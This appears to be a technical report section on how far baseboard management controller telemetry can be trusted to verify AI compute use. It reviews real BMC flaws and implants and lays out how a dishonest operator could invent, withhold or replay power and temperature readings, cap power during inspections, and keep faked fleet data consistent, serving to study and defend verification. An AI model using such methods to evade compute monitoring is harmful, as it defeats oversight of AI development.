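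An operator can limit the damage by dividing a fleet among several managers, giving the telemetry software accounts that can only read data, and requiring two people to approve a firmware update. These measures work against intruders but do not constrain a dishonest prover, who chooses the passwords, designs the network and appoints both approvers. The prover may still be unable to sign firmware if the server manufacturer keeps the signing key, but an operator that builds its own version of OpenBMC may hold that key.

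### Two borderline fleets

A fleet may contain servers from four brands that all license AMI's firmware and adapt it to their own boards. A flaw in the shared code can expose all four brands. An attacker still has to exploit it on each server, and the brands may be vulnerable for different periods because each has to pass AMI's fix on to its customers. If the brands use separate signing keys, someone who steals one key can alter only that brand's firmware.

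Someone who secretly added code to AMI's own development system could reach all four brands through ordinary updates, as long as none of them noticed the change before releasing it. That system is a shared control point by the definition above, although the code would spread slowly, as each brand issued its update and the operator installed it. An operator can therefore tell little from the number of brands on an equipment list about how independent the readings are.

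The second fleet has ten unconnected management networks, but all ten get their firmware from one update server. An intruder on one network cannot move directly to the others. However, if the BMCs install whatever the server sends, anyone who controls the server can control every BMC in the fleet, even though the networks are separate.

If the BMCs check signatures, an intruder on the update server cannot install altered firmware. The intruder can still withhold a security fix or, if the BMCs accept old versions, send one with a known flaw. Either would leave a shared weakness to exploit on each network. The server becomes a control point again if it also holds the signing key. An operator might keep the key there to make releasing updates easier.

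### How a shared cause changes the odds

Reliability engineers have long studied similar problems in safety equipment. A plant may have three pumps so that one can fail without causing an accident, but a single maintenance error can disable all three. This is a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly separate safeguards fail together. According to the textbook *Risk Assessment*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 suggests using the beta-factor model to account for such failures.

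The model divides each component's risk into a part that affects it alone and a part that affects all the components at once. For three components, the chance that all fail is approximately:

**P = βQ + [(1 − β)Q]³**

- **Q** is the chance that any one component fails.
- **β** (beta) is the fraction of that chance that comes from a shared cause.
- **P** is the chance that all three fail.

For a verifier, the three components could be the GPU, tray and power-shelf readings for one rack. If each channel has a 5% chance of being compromised and the channels are independent, β is zero and the chance that all three are compromised is 0.05³, or 0.0125%.

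If a tenth of each channel's 5% risk comes from a shared cause, the shared part is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 and each channel's separate risk is 0.045. The chance that all three are compromised is then 0.005 + 0.045³, or about 0.51%, which is about 41 times higher than if the channels were fully independent. Both the 5% and the tenth are illustrative assumptions, not measurements from real data centers.

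Almost all of the 0.51% comes from the shared cause, so adding more channels of the same kind barely helps. A fourth channel would cut it only to 0.50%. Reducing the shared fraction from a tenth to a hundredth would cut it to 0.06% with three channels.

The model fits deliberate falsification poorly. Engineers can estimate β for worn pumps from records of past failures because those failures are not deliberate. An attacker chooses how to cause a failure, and will prefer the shared cause if taking over one fleet manager is easier than taking over three channels separately. The true value of β could then be close to one, and the chance that all three channels are compromised would be close to 5%.

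Even 5% may be too low if the prover is dishonest. A prover that runs the fleet manager already controls whatever passes through it, so the remaining uncertainty is whether it wants to cheat. It can also make its false figures agree, whereas three accidental faults would probably produce different errors that a verifier could spot.

The formula can also overstate the danger, because it assumes that a shared cause affects every channel. A fleet manager that collects only BMC data cannot rewrite a GPU reading that reaches the verifier through the host. To estimate the risk for a real fleet, a verifier would need to know which readings each control point can change and who controls it.

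## Documented vulnerabilities and firmware implants

Researchers have reported flaws in BMCs since at least 2013, and attackers have exploited some of them. Some reports describe laboratory tests, others describe attacks on working servers, and one describes an attack that the companies involved say never happened. A verifier needs to distinguish these cases because an exploitable flaw is weaker evidence against a fleet's readings than an actual attack.

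Most of the cases concern vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone do something the product's designers did not intend. A firmware implant is malicious code that someone has placed in a device's firmware, where it can survive reinstallation of the operating system. Every BMC with a faulty firmware version has the vulnerability, even if nobody has put an implant in it. A firmware update can remove a vulnerability, but it may not remove an implant that is already there, and the implant may be able to block the update.

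| Grade of evidence | What it establishes | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw found by researchers | An attack is possible on the affected products | IPMI password weakness (2013), Supermicro firmware (2013), ASPEED chips (2019), Cloudborne (2019), runZero's findings (2026) |
| Exploitation confirmed | Attackers have used a flaw on real servers | AMI MegaRAC login bypass (2025) |
| Implant recovered from a real machine | Attackers have kept malicious code in a BMC | iLOBleed (2021) |
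| Allegation unproved | Someone has reported an attack, but others deny it and the evidence is not public | Bloomberg's report on Supermicro (2018) |

A case's grade can change. The AMI flaw was only a research finding for about three months before the US government confirmed that attackers were using it.

### The password weakness in IPMI 2.0

IPMI 2.0 has a flaw in its login procedure (CVE-2013-4786). When someone asks to log in, the BMC replies with a hash, a code calculated partly from the account's password, before they have proved that they know the password. Anyone who has the hash can test password guesses on their own computer, where the BMC can't lock the account or log the failed attempts. The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026) gives the flaw's severity as 7.5 out of 10 and quotes Dell's view that the problem is inherent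 in the standard.

IPMI 2.0 requires this reply, so a manufacturer can't remove the flaw without departing from the standard. According to *Lights Out* (2026), a conference presentation by HD Moore, founder of the security company runZero, the standard also requires the BMC to store each password in recoverable form. Someone who obtains a discarded server can therefore recover a password that other machines still use. The US government's first warning about these problems, CISA's *Risks of Using the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI)* (2013), advised owners to erase the passwords from old servers or destroy the chips that held them.

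Some manufacturers have since added their own protection, but they don't seem to have published how it works, according to *In Which I Savagely Impugn the Honor and Monoculture of IPMI*, a critical history of the standard. Security researchers at NVIDIA tested the login procedure and found that it still disclosed hashes, although an attacker needed a valid username. This requirement offers little protection on servers where every unit has the same well-known administrator username.

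Operators can limit the damage without a new standard by keeping BMCs off the public internet, using long random passwords, doing routine work through Redfish, and turning off IPMI where they don't need it.

In July 2026 the security firm Lava published a scan of the internet. According to BTW Media, on 6 May 2026 Lava counted 36,872 public addresses at which a baseboard management controller answered over IPMI. Of these, 24,650 (66.9%) sent a password hash before login. Both figures count addresses on one day, and an address may lead to more than one server or pass to another owner a week later.

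Lava matched disclosed hashes to weak passwords at 6,240 addresses that accepted an empty username and to common passwords at 2,340 addresses with a named account. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports that the researchers judged about a third of the hashes recoverable. The two groups would make up 35% of the 24,650 addresses if they don't overlap, so they may be the source of that estimate. Lava stopped before logging in, so the scan can't show how many of the passwords still worked or how many controllers an intruder had already entered.

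Two of the servers belonged to a company that rents out GPUs. They were current Supermicro models, each with its own factory password of ten capital letters. There are about 141 trillion such passwords, but Lava estimated that eight GPUs could try them all in an hour. The researchers recovered both passwords and told the rental company the same day, and it closed the exposure. Supermicro repeated its advice to change the factory password during setup and told Lava that it would review the format for future hardware.

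In a separate scan, Moore found 40,634 public hosts that answered over IPMI, of which 24,129 (59.4%) disclosed a hash. Another of his tables, for a slightly different set of hosts, gives 23,288. The near-match with Lava's total is reassuring, but the two scans are not fully independent. Both drew their targets from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, so both could be missing any controller that Shodan missed.

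Moore also looked for two other weaknesses from 2013: a setting that let users skip the password check, and anonymous logins. The government's warning had told administrators to disable both. By 2026, only 1.7% of the hosts that answered over IPMI still let users skip the password check, while 18.7% accepted a login without a username. Hash disclosure remained far more common than either.

### Flaws in firmware and chips

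Dan Farmer, a security researcher, brought many of these problems to public attention in January 2013. In *IPMI*, Farmer (2013) wrote that a BMC can take full control of its host's memory, and that the host can neither see nor stop it. In a follow-up that July, he attributed the problems to the standard itself, the manufacturers' products and the customers' habits. He wrote that it was not unusual for large organizations to have groups of 100,000 or more servers with the same IPMI password, which often stayed unchanged for years. Customers also could not examine what a BMC was doing or back up its firmware, so they could not restore a known good copy.

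Farmer offered little data, and Bonkoski and Halderman (2013), two researchers at the University of Michigan, called his early criticisms largely conjecture. Their paper, *Illuminating the Security Issues with Lights-Out Server Management*, describes how they and Russ Bielawski tested those criticisms on one Supermicro server. The BMC's web pages checked a user's permissions only in the user's own browser. The firmware also failed to limit the length of user input, a common programming error that can let an attacker run their own code. The researchers used these flaws to take full control of the BMC, from which an attacker could go on to control the host.

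The researchers then quickly checked all 64 BMC firmware files that Supermicro offered for download. Thirty of them, covering 135 models, appeared to have the same flaws. Supermicro said it was working on a fix. The researchers concluded that Farmer was right to be concerned, and urged manufacturers to sign firmware and make BMCs check the signature before installing it.

Bonkoski and Halderman did not establish whether attackers were using such flaws, as they had only anecdotal reports of spam sent from BMCs. They also left open whether malicious code could survive a firmware update, but a later implant did.

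A flaw in the BMC's chip can affect several manufacturers at once. *CVE-2019-6260* (2019) is the first-hand account of one such flaw in ASPEED's AST2400 and AST2500, predecessors of the AST2600 used on the Argus card. These chips have built-in links that let software on the host read and change the BMC's memory, so an attacker with full control of the host needs no BMC password. In a few unusual setups, the same access is possible from the network. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-6260* (2019), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10.

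The flaw makes agreement between in-band and out-of-band readings weaker evidence. On an affected server, someone who controlled the host could alter both, since the host can change the memory that holds the BMC's copy. Farmer's description of a host that is powerless against its BMC did not apply to these chips.

Firmware can switch off each of the links, so owners don't have to replace the chips. In *Baseboard Management Controller (BMC) Security Vulnerabilities*, Supermicro told customers that it was working with ASPEED on fixes. But Moore notes that affected parts continued to ship for years after January 2019, and an operator can't tell from the chip's model number whether a server is safe. The firmware version also matters. When Cloudflare checked its fleet for a set of BMC flaws with Quanta, one of its manufacturers, it found that some firmware versions were vulnerable and others were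 not. It then tested a patch and installed it on the affected BMCs.

More recent firmware has flaws too. In August 2026, runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* announced vulnerabilities in OpenBMC, AMI's MegaRAC and the controllers of Supermicro, HPE, Dell, Fujitsu and others. An attacker could use them to control or disrupt a BMC and perhaps move on to other machines. Moore counts 123 confirmed findings, 23 of them of critical or high severity. Most require a valid login, but he reports four ways to gain administrator access on three manufacturers' firmware without one.

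The company is holding back technical details while manufacturers prepare fixes, so outsiders can't yet check most of these findings. It also sells software that finds such devices on a network, so it has a commercial reason to publicize the findings. It recommends installing manufacturers' updates as they appear and, until then, allowing access to BMCs only from a separate management network.

### Attacks on real servers

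The best-documented exploitation involves AMI's MegaRAC firmware, which many server brands license. AMI's *Redfish Authentication Bypass* (11 March 2025), the official record of CVE-2024-54085, describes a flaw that lets a remote attacker bypass the login and has the maximum severity score of 10. The flaw affects MegaRAC SPx 12 before version 12.7 and MegaRAC SPx 13 before version 13.5. Installing one of these two versions, or the equivalent update from the server's manufacturer, fixes it.

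On 25 June 2025, CISA added the flaw to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, which US federal agencies must fix by a deadline. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalog, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. Eclypsium, which discovered the flaw, searched the catalog for earlier BMC entries and found none, although a keyword search could miss an entry with an unusual description.

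Eclypsium explains that an attacker who uses the flaw to get past the login can control the server remotely, alter its firmware and restart it endlessly. Goodin (2025), in *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets*, reported that the flaw could give attackers complete control of thousands of servers. There is much less public information on what attackers have actually done with it. The official catalog marks the flaw as actively exploited but names no victim and gives no number of attacks, so it doesn't show how widespread the exploitation is.

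The catalog also listed no BMC flaw until 2025, although Moore's timeline includes attacks between the government's 2013 warning and that entry. The timeline lists a 2017 flaw in HPE's controllers as the one attackers have exploited most on those products, and it dates JungleSec, a ransomware campaign that involved BMCs, to 2018. The absence of BMC flaws from the catalog before 2025 was therefore weak evidence that attackers were not using any.

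Lava's scan also found a ransom note on the login page of one older HPE controller. The note claimed that the server's data was encrypted and demanded 0.3 bitcoin. Help Net Security could not confirm that the data was encrypted, but the note does show that an intruder had reached the controller and changed its login text. Changing a notice is much easier than changing a sensor reading, because administrators can normally edit notices but have no ordinary setting for the measured temperature.

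All of these attacks were on individual BMCs, so they are a poor guide to how often attackers get into fleet managers, which give access to far more readings.

### iLOBleed, an implant that faked its own removal

On 28 December 2021, the Iranian security company Amnpardaz reported an implant, which it named iLOBleed, in Integrated Lights-Out (iLO), the management controller in HPE servers. Security Affairs quotes the company as saying that, as far as it knew, this was the first report of real-world malware in iLO firmware. The Record reports that Amnpardaz had investigated several incidents since 2020 in which attackers hid in the controller to stay on a server after its owner reinstalled the operating system. The attackers disguised the implant as an ordinary module of HPE's firmware.

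iLOBleed could wipe a server's disks. Malware with this purpose usually does its damage once and has no further use, but Amnpardaz concluded that this implant was meant to stay hidden for a long time. It could wait in the controller while the owner rebuilt the server.

iLOBleed persisted by blocking firmware updates. When an administrator tried to install new firmware, it displayed a simulated upgrade and then showed the new version number, so the administrator would have no obvious reason to look further.

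The attackers made one mistake, according to IT World Canada's account of Amnpardaz's report. HPE had redesigned the controller's web page in newer versions, but iLOBleed still showed the old design beside the new version number. Critical Insight's *The ILOBleed Vulnerability and IPMI Network Security* gives the example of a controller that reports version 2.55 but has the earlier blue login screen. It warns that the attackers could easily correct this and may already have done so.

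Comparing the installed firmware with a clean copy would be a better test. However, Critical Insight notes that HPE does not let customers read the firmware directly, so Amnpardaz's researchers had to find another way to extract it. An ordinary owner would have had little evidence beyond what the controller displayed.

This is the closest of these cases to falsified telemetry. The BMC's firmware supplies the version number, just as it supplies power readings, and administrators usually accept both. An infected controller could have given a verifier a false firmware version, even over an encrypted connection to the right device. None of these accounts mentions a change to power or temperature readings, but an implant that controlled what the firmware displayed had already overcome much of the difficulty of falsifying them.

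iLOBleed also illustrates why patching a vulnerability is not the same as removing an implant. HPE (2022) told customers that the flaw affected iLO 4, that it had issued a fix in 2017 and that iLO 2, 3 and 5 were not affected. Amnpardaz's first incidents came three years after the fix. Some owners may never have installed it, but an attacker could also replace fixed firmware with an older, vulnerable version. According to SecurityWeek, this was possible on most systems, while HPE's Gen10 servers had a setting to prevent it. The setting was off by default.

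In *DIVD-2021-00039*, the case file of a Dutch group that warns owners about security flaws, Hulshof recommended installing the latest firmware, then version 2.79. This is sensible for a clean controller, but on an infected one the update might only appear to succeed. IT World Canada reported that neither updating the firmware nor unplugging the controller's network cable was enough to prevent infection. Even with the cable unplugged, software on the host can communicate with the controller.

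Nobody has established publicly who made iLOBleed or exactly how it got onto the servers. SecurityWeek places the known targets in Iran and says a sophisticated, probably state-backed group was likely responsible. Most of the details come from Amnpardaz, which has a commercial interest in the subject. Padvish's *What is iLO?* advertises the company's service for finding the implant. HPE's notice supports the account of which product was vulnerable and when the fix appeared, but relies on Amnpardaz for the discovery.

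In Moore's August 2026 review of BMC attacks, iLOBleed is still the only implant found on working servers. *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware*, a 2025 report on ways around Supermicro's firmware checks, compares the possible result with iLOBleed, but it describes flaws that researchers found, not an implant on a working server. Implants may be rare, but the lack of other cases may also reflect how seldom anyone looks, given that Amnpardaz's customers needed a specialist to find one that had been active since 2020.

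### Servers that change hands

Some cloud companies rent out "bare-metal" servers, where a customer gets the whole machine instead of a share of one. If the company erases the disks but does not reinstall the BMC's firmware before renting the machine to the next customer, anything the first customer put in that firmware remains.

In 2019, Eclypsium demonstrated that altered BMC firmware could remain on a bare-metal server after the server passed to a new customer, and named the flaw Cloudborne. Ars Technica's *Supermicro hardware weaknesses let researchers backdoor an IBM cloud server* identifies the service as IBM's SoftLayer and the hardware as Supermicro's. The researchers installed the altered firmware themselves, so Cloudborne is not evidence that any attacker had left an implant on IBM's servers.

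Moore told Ars Technica that he had found much the same thing in 2012 and 2013 at a different provider, which had also failed to detect and replace modified firmware. He considered renting a server with an active BMC very dangerous because a customer could not be sure that nobody had tampered with it beforehand. He said that the largest cloud providers had hardware to defend against this, but that users of standard Supermicro boards were at risk.

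Providers can reinstall the BMC's firmware between customers, using a method that does not rely on the old firmware. They can also block customers from reaching the BMC at all. According to Moore's 2026 presentation, bare-metal providers disable the channel that lets host software administer the BMC.

For a verifier, Cloudborne adds former customers to the list of people who might have altered a BMC. A prover that rented its GPUs could be honest, control its own staff and still send false readings because an earlier customer altered the BMC.

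### The disputed Supermicro report

In October 2018, *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese operatives had hidden tiny chips on Supermicro server boards during manufacture and that the boards had reached large American companies, including Apple and Amazon. Such a chip would have been a hardware implant, harder to remove than altered firmware. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the report. Bloomberg relied on anonymous sources and did not produce an altered board for others to examine.

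Without a board to examine, outsiders cannot confirm what the chip did or whether it existed. Bloomberg's report is therefore an unproved allegation and gives a verifier no reason to trust Supermicro's hardware less than another manufacturer's. Factory tampering is still a risk to plan for, regardless of the report, because suppliers have access to the hardware.

### Falsified readings and isolated clusters

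None of these cases shows anyone falsifying power or temperature readings, on a single server or across a fleet. The known attackers wanted ransom payments, lasting access or the destruction of data, and a false power reading would not have helped with any of these. A prover hiding a training run, however, would have a strong reason to falsify such readings.

Victims might also fail to notice false readings, because a power reading that is 10% too low may look like an ordinary difference between two machines, whereas a wiped disk is obvious. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that falsification is difficult, though it is not evidence that anyone has done it at scale either. The one documented implant affected a single generation of one manufacturer's controllers, and accounts of it describe incidents on particular servers, with no sign of coordinated false readings from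 thousands.

The internet scans are even less informative about large AI clusters. In NVIDIA's racks, the BMCs have a dedicated management network with its own switches. If the operator has kept that network off the internet, a scan finds none of its BMCs, so the 36,872 addresses can't indicate how many AI servers have the same weakness. The two servers at the GPU rental company show only that some operators of AI hardware have left BMCs exposed.

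A cluster that doesn't appear in internet scans may be no better protected than one that does. Moore had data on 130,448 devices inside companies' networks, nearly all of them BMCs. Of the 72,996 that answered over IPMI, 61,817 (85%) disclosed a password hash. In his tables, the comparable share on the public internet is either 46% or 59%. He attributes the lower figures to survivor bias. Owners have had years to fix or disconnect the most vulnerable public controllers, so those still online are better protected. A controller on an internal network can keep its original settings unnoticed.

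Moore found 694 HPE controllers in service that still used the factory password printed on their labels. Only six were on the public internet, so a scan from outside would have missed 99% of them.

These companies are not a random sample and may differ from operators of AI clusters; for example, their equipment is often older. Of the 694 controllers, 669 were iLO 4, the generation that iLOBleed infected, and only one was the newer iLO 5. Moore cautions that he had not finished testing the factory passwords that mix letters and digits, which newer models use, so the real number could be higher.

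Isolating a controller from the internet reduces the number of people who can try to attack it, because outsiders can't send it login requests. An attacker must instead go through the host, a stolen administrator login, a supplier's update or the fleet manager. Farmer warned in 2013 that an intruder who took over one server would have full access to the private management network behind it, although operators can now block that route on many machines.

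## False, withheld and replayed readings

Someone who controls a BMC, whether an intruder or the prover, could mislead a verifier by inventing a reading, withholding one, replaying an old one, or changing the machine so that a correct reading gives the wrong impression. The table uses the compute tray from the earlier example, which draws 7,015 W when busy.

| Method | Example | Is the reading correct? | Does it leave a gap in the record? |
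|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing a value | The BMC reports 4,000 W while the tray draws 7,015 W | No | No |
| Withholding a value | The BMC sends nothing for an hour | There is no reading | Yes, if the verifier expected one |
| Replaying a value | The BMC sends last night's readings, from when the tray was idle | It was correct last night | No |
| Changing the machine | The BMC limits the tray to 4,000 W while inspectors are present | Yes | No |

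A defense against one method may not stop another. For example, if each sensor signed its own readings, the BMC could not invent a power figure without the verifier noticing, but it could still cap the tray's power and pass on a correctly signed reading of 4,000 W.

### Inventing a value

A BMC with genuine firmware can still report a number that no sensor produced. One legitimate way is through IPMI's optional command for setting a sensor's value. Intel lets manufacturers decide which sensors accept the command, and the BMC returns an error if software tries to set any other. Le Goater (2017), in *ipmi: add SET_SENSOR_READING command*, describes a harmless use on one family of servers, where the command updates two "sensors" that show boot progress and boot count, neither of which is a physical measurement.

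OpenBMC has had a similar feature for testing. In *Faking Sensor Readings*, rgrs (2019) asked other OpenBMC developers how to fake temperatures to check that a server's fans sped up and slowed down correctly. One developer replied that his team had modified the driver that reads the sensor. Another, from Intel, said some OpenBMC sensor programs accept new values directly, including over Redfish. When rgrs tried to write a value, the reading stayed at 18.5 °C.

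OpenBMC's *Allow sensor value override in mfg mode only* has since stopped users from changing readings on machines in normal operation. It limits these overrides to manufacturing mode, a special state for factory tests. In the developers' own trial, someone had to be at the machine to turn that mode on. This requirement would stop many remote intruders, but not a prover's staff, who can walk up to any server.

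In 2020, OpenBMC added a build option that removes the restriction. Tanous, a Google engineer, suggested moving the check into the individual sensors so the software could distinguish values that should be settable during tests from those that should be settable in normal use. Lee's *Modify set-value function from external* moved the check from the web server to the sensor programs. The unrestricted override is off by default, and OpenBMC warns that a related group of testing features must be off in production firmware. A copy of OpenBMC's options for the web server itself no longer lists an override.

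Other organizations still use such features. Google's *bmcweb* change (2023) restored the older override code in the company's version of the web server, and Google checked the result with a fan test. openUBMC's *Set Sensor Reading* (2025) describes a command in another BMC firmware project that sets a sensor's current value, with options to start and stop a test.

Engineers have good reasons for these features, since heating a real server to 90 °C to test an alarm could damage it. Their existence doesn't show that anyone has used them to deceive an outsider. But an operator that builds its own firmware can turn on an override that is off by default, and a verifier could not detect this from the reading alone. Someone who can install altered firmware doesn't need an override, because the firmware writes every value the BMC sends. iLOBleed's false version number came from altered firmware.

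### Reporting one temperature and cooling by another

A BMC can report a false low temperature while still using the real one to control the server's fans. The false report therefore doesn't have to make the server overheat, as it could if the BMC slowed the fans in response to it.

OpenBMC's fan-control program divides a server into zones and adjusts the fans in each to keep temperatures within set margins. According to OpenBMC, the program can get temperatures from the Linux hardware interface, over IPMI, or from D-Bus, the message system the BMC's programs use to share readings. OpenBMC's *How to Configure Phosphor-pid-control* explains that a configuration setting selects the source.

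Suppose a processor is at 80 °C and someone changes the shared D-Bus reading to 55 °C. If the Redfish interface uses the shared reading, the verifier receives 55 °C. If the fan program reads the hardware directly, the fans still run fast enough for 80 °C. If it also uses the shared reading, the fans slow down and the processor gets hotter. Developers rely on this second arrangement when they fake temperatures to test fans. Altered firmware could prevent the overheating by keeping one value for the fans and another for the verifier, so the fact that a server never overheats is not evidence that its reported temperatures are correct.

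This separation can fail if equipment outside the server also uses the reported value. Herrlin describes a 2009 project at an Intel data center in Santa Clara, California, in which the building's cooling equipment responded to intake temperatures from the servers' own sensors. In such a building, a false intake temperature could make the room warmer or colder, and staff or other sensors might notice the change.

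### Withholding readings

Missing readings are easiest to notice when the verifier knows how many to expect. If a tray should report once a minute, a full day's record has 1,440 readings, and a record missing an hour has 1,380. If the BMC reports only when power changes, the verifier has no fixed number to check against.

A BMC can also respond to a request without giving a value. In IPMI, it can mark a reading as unavailable, typically because the part is not present. This leaves a gap in the record with an innocent explanation, and the verifier would have to inspect the server to confirm that the part was missing. IPMI also lets software delete a sensor's description. A program that uses these descriptions to decide which sensors to read would then skip that sensor, and the verifier would need an earlier list to notice the omission.

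Alarms are even easier to suppress. GSI's *IPMI Platform Management* (2016), an administrator's notes from a German physics laboratory, includes an ordinary command for changing the temperatures at which a sensor raises an alarm, with example upper limits of 60, 65 and 80 °C. If someone raised the limits, a verifier that received only alarms couldn't tell a hot machine from a cool one, because neither would trigger an alarm.

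Readings can also be missing from servers that no one has tampered with. OpenBMC's *Fix ExitAirTempSensor calculation* makes the temperature of the outgoing air unavailable when airflow is very low, because the formula for estimating it doesn't work at that level. Before the fix, servers sometimes raised a false critical alarm when they powered on.

An agreement would therefore have to allow some missing data, and a prover could deliberately use up the whole allowance. A prover required to supply 99% of readings over a 30-day month could withhold 7.2 hours of readings and choose which hours. That loss would matter little to a verifier trying to detect months of training, but it would be serious for one looking for a short test.

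### Replaying old readings

Replayed readings can be harder to recognize than invented ones because they came from a real machine. Their noise is realistic, and power and temperature rise and fall together as they should, so a verifier that looked only for implausible numbers would miss them.

IPMI replies contain no time of measurement, so an old reading looks the same as a new one. Redfish reports can include a time, but the BMC supplies the time too. A verifier could look for long sequences that repeat exactly, since two busy periods would almost never produce the same thousand readings in the same order. This works only if the verifier has kept the original sequence or the BMC replays it more than once.

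A common defense against replay is to send a fresh random number with each request and require a signed reply that contains it. An intruder on the network or in the fleet manager who doesn't have the signing key then cannot pass off a recorded reply as a new one. The BMC itself can still replay old readings, because it can put the new random number beside yesterday's power reading and sign both.

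The verifier could test the machine instead, for example by choosing a time and asking the operator to run a known program for ten minutes. Power should rise when the program starts and fall when it stops. A recording made the night before would not include that rise. The test is weaker against altered firmware that has access to the real power reading, because the firmware could add a matching rise to the false figures. The test would also interrupt the operator's work, so the verifier could not run it on every tray all the time.

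### Changing the machine

An operator can use a power cap to mislead an inspector without falsifying any data. Suppose a tray runs at 7 kW for a 30-day month, except during a two-hour inspection, when the operator caps it at 4 kW. The tray uses 5,034 kWh that month, only 6 kWh less than it would without the cap. An inspector who assumed the two hours were typical would estimate 2,880 kWh for the month, 43% too low.

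The remedy is to measure for longer, because if the verifier has correct readings for the whole month, the prover can make power look low only by keeping it low, which normally means doing less computing. A power cap therefore mainly threatens occasional inspections. GSI's notes list other commands that change the machine in similar ways, including switching the power off and changing the fan mode.

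On some servers the BMC can change the main processor's voltage. In *PMFault*, Chen and Oswald (2023) studied the Supermicro X11SSL-CF, where the BMC connects to the processor's voltage regulator over PMBus, a version of the I2C bus for power equipment. The bus carries both voltage readings to the BMC and commands that change the voltage. The researchers permanently damaged the processor by raising its voltage as high as 2.84 V, above its specified maximum of 1.52 V.

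The regulator on that board was connected to the bus by default, but small switches called jumpers could disconnect it. Two other boards, ASRock's E3C246D4I-2T and Supermicro's X11SPG-TF, had no such jumpers, so the connection was permanent. Supermicro told the researchers that the attacks do not work on its 12th generation of boards, which check the BMC's firmware and filter commands on the bus. The company was looking into fixes for the 11th generation, which includes the X11SSL-CF.

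The finding means that a BMC with this access can alter a processor's electricity supply as well as measure it. The power that a chip uses for calculation is roughly proportional to the square of its voltage, so lowering the voltage by 5% at the same clock speed would reduce that power by about 10%. A verifier who estimated computation from power would then underestimate it by about 10%, even though every reading was correct. If the voltage is too low, however, the processor makes errors, which limits the reduction. Chen and Oswald tested main processors on ordinary servers, so their results do not establish that a BMC can do this to the GPUs in an AI rack.

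### Checking power against heat

A verifier can compare readings with each other, since nearly all the electricity that a server uses becomes heat. In an air-cooled server, the air carries most of that heat away, and the power should match the warming of the air:

**P = ρ·c_p·V·ΔT**

- **P** is the heat removed, in kilowatts.
- **ρ** (rho) is the density of the air.
- **c_p** is the heat needed to warm a kilogram of air by one degree.
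- **V** is the airflow, in cubic meters per second.
- **ΔT** is how much warmer the air is when it leaves than when it enters, in kelvins (K). A difference of 1 K is the same as a difference of 1 °C.

For air at ordinary room conditions, ρ·c_p is about 1.2 kJ/(m³·K). If a server draws 10 kW and its fans move 0.5 m³ of air per second, the air warms by 10 ÷ (1.2 × 0.5) = 16.7 K. At 6 kW, it would warm by 10 K. Air that enters at 28.2 °C would leave at 44.9 °C if the server draws 10 kW and at 38.2 °C if it draws 6 kW.

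Now suppose the BMC reports 6 kW when the server is drawing 10 kW. If the other readings are correct, they imply 10 kW, so the verifier can see that something is wrong. To hide the difference, the BMC would also have to report one of the following:

- an outlet temperature of 38.2 °C instead of 44.9 °C
- an airflow of 0.3 m³/s instead of 0.5 m³/s
- an intake temperature of 34.9 °C instead of 28.2 °C, which the servers on either side would probably contradict

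If one BMC supplies all the values, its firmware can calculate a consistent set of false ones as easily as the verifier can check them, so agreement among the values doesn't show that they are true. Agreement would be much stronger evidence if the outlet temperature or the airflow came from an instrument outside the server.

Some genuine firmware already does this arithmetic. *Add exit air temp sensor* (Feist, 2018) added a "sensor" to OpenBMC that calculates the outlet temperature from the server's power and airflow. A later change, *ExitAirSensor* (Feist, 2019), takes the power reading from the power supplies. A copy of the code published by Google derives airflow from fan speeds. On a server with this sensor, a false reading of 6 kW at the power supplies would automatically produce a matching outlet temperature.

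Even with separate instruments, the check is imprecise. ENERGY STAR allows an error of 2 °C in intake temperature. If the outlet sensor has the same tolerance, the measured rise could be wrong by up to 4 K. A server drawing 10 kW could then appear to draw from 7.6 to 12.4 kW, and one drawing 6 kW could appear to draw from 3.6 to 8.4 kW. These ranges overlap, so in the worst case the verifier could not tell the two servers apart.

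Altitude also affects the temperature rise, because thinner air carries less heat. In air 10% less dense, the 10 kW server would warm the air by 18.5 K instead of 16.7 K. Another version of the code from Google includes an altitude factor of 1.14. A verifier who used the wrong factor might suspect an honest operator.

The same equation applies to liquid-cooled AI racks, which need much less flow. Water absorbs about 4.18 kJ per liter for each degree it warms, so 2 liters per second would remove 120 kW from a rack while warming by 14.4 K. If the building's own equipment measures the water's flow and temperature, those values don't come from the BMCs.

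### Deceiving a verifier across a whole fleet

At the earlier rate of 864,000 readings a day for each machine, the 504 compute trays in the 28-rack fleet would produce about 435 million readings a day. Software could easily generate that many false readings, but it would be much harder to keep them consistent with each other and with what happens in the building.

Faked readings need realistic noise, because identical trays don't draw exactly the same power. Their chips and sensors vary slightly, so 504 trays that all reported 4,000 W would look suspicious. Multiplying each true reading by 0.6 would preserve the differences between trays, but a tray that really draws 1,000 W when idle would then report 600 W, which might be less than that model can draw while switched on. A verifier who had measured a few trays independently would notice.

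Convincing false readings must also reproduce the timing of real ones. When a large training job starts or stops, thousands of GPUs change their power use almost simultaneously, while temperatures change more slowly because metal and coolant take time to warm or cool. The false readings must also agree with those from the power shelves. If the 18 trays in one rack reported a total of 76 kW while the shelves reported delivering 126 kW, the 50 kW discrepancy would be obvious. A falsifier would therefore have to alter the shelf controllers as well as the tray BMCs, or edit the readings in the fleet manager instead.

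Component failures make a false record harder to maintain over time. If each tray had a one-in-a-thousand chance per day of a fault that needs repair, the fleet would have about 15 repairs a month, and the false record would have to include them. If a fan failed last week and a technician replaced it, a replay of last week's data would show the fault again. A replacement tray might also arrive with genuine firmware and report 7,000 W in a rack where its neighbors all falsely report 4,200 W. The falsifier would have to alter the new tray's firmware before the verifier saw the difference.

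Smaller lies avoid many of these problems. The fleet draws about 3,360 kW when busy, so lowering every reading by 5% would hide 168 kW, enough for about 100 GPUs. A 5% error is within what ENERGY STAR allows for each server, although errors all in the same direction might look odd. Hiding 2,000 busy GPUs would require far larger errors.

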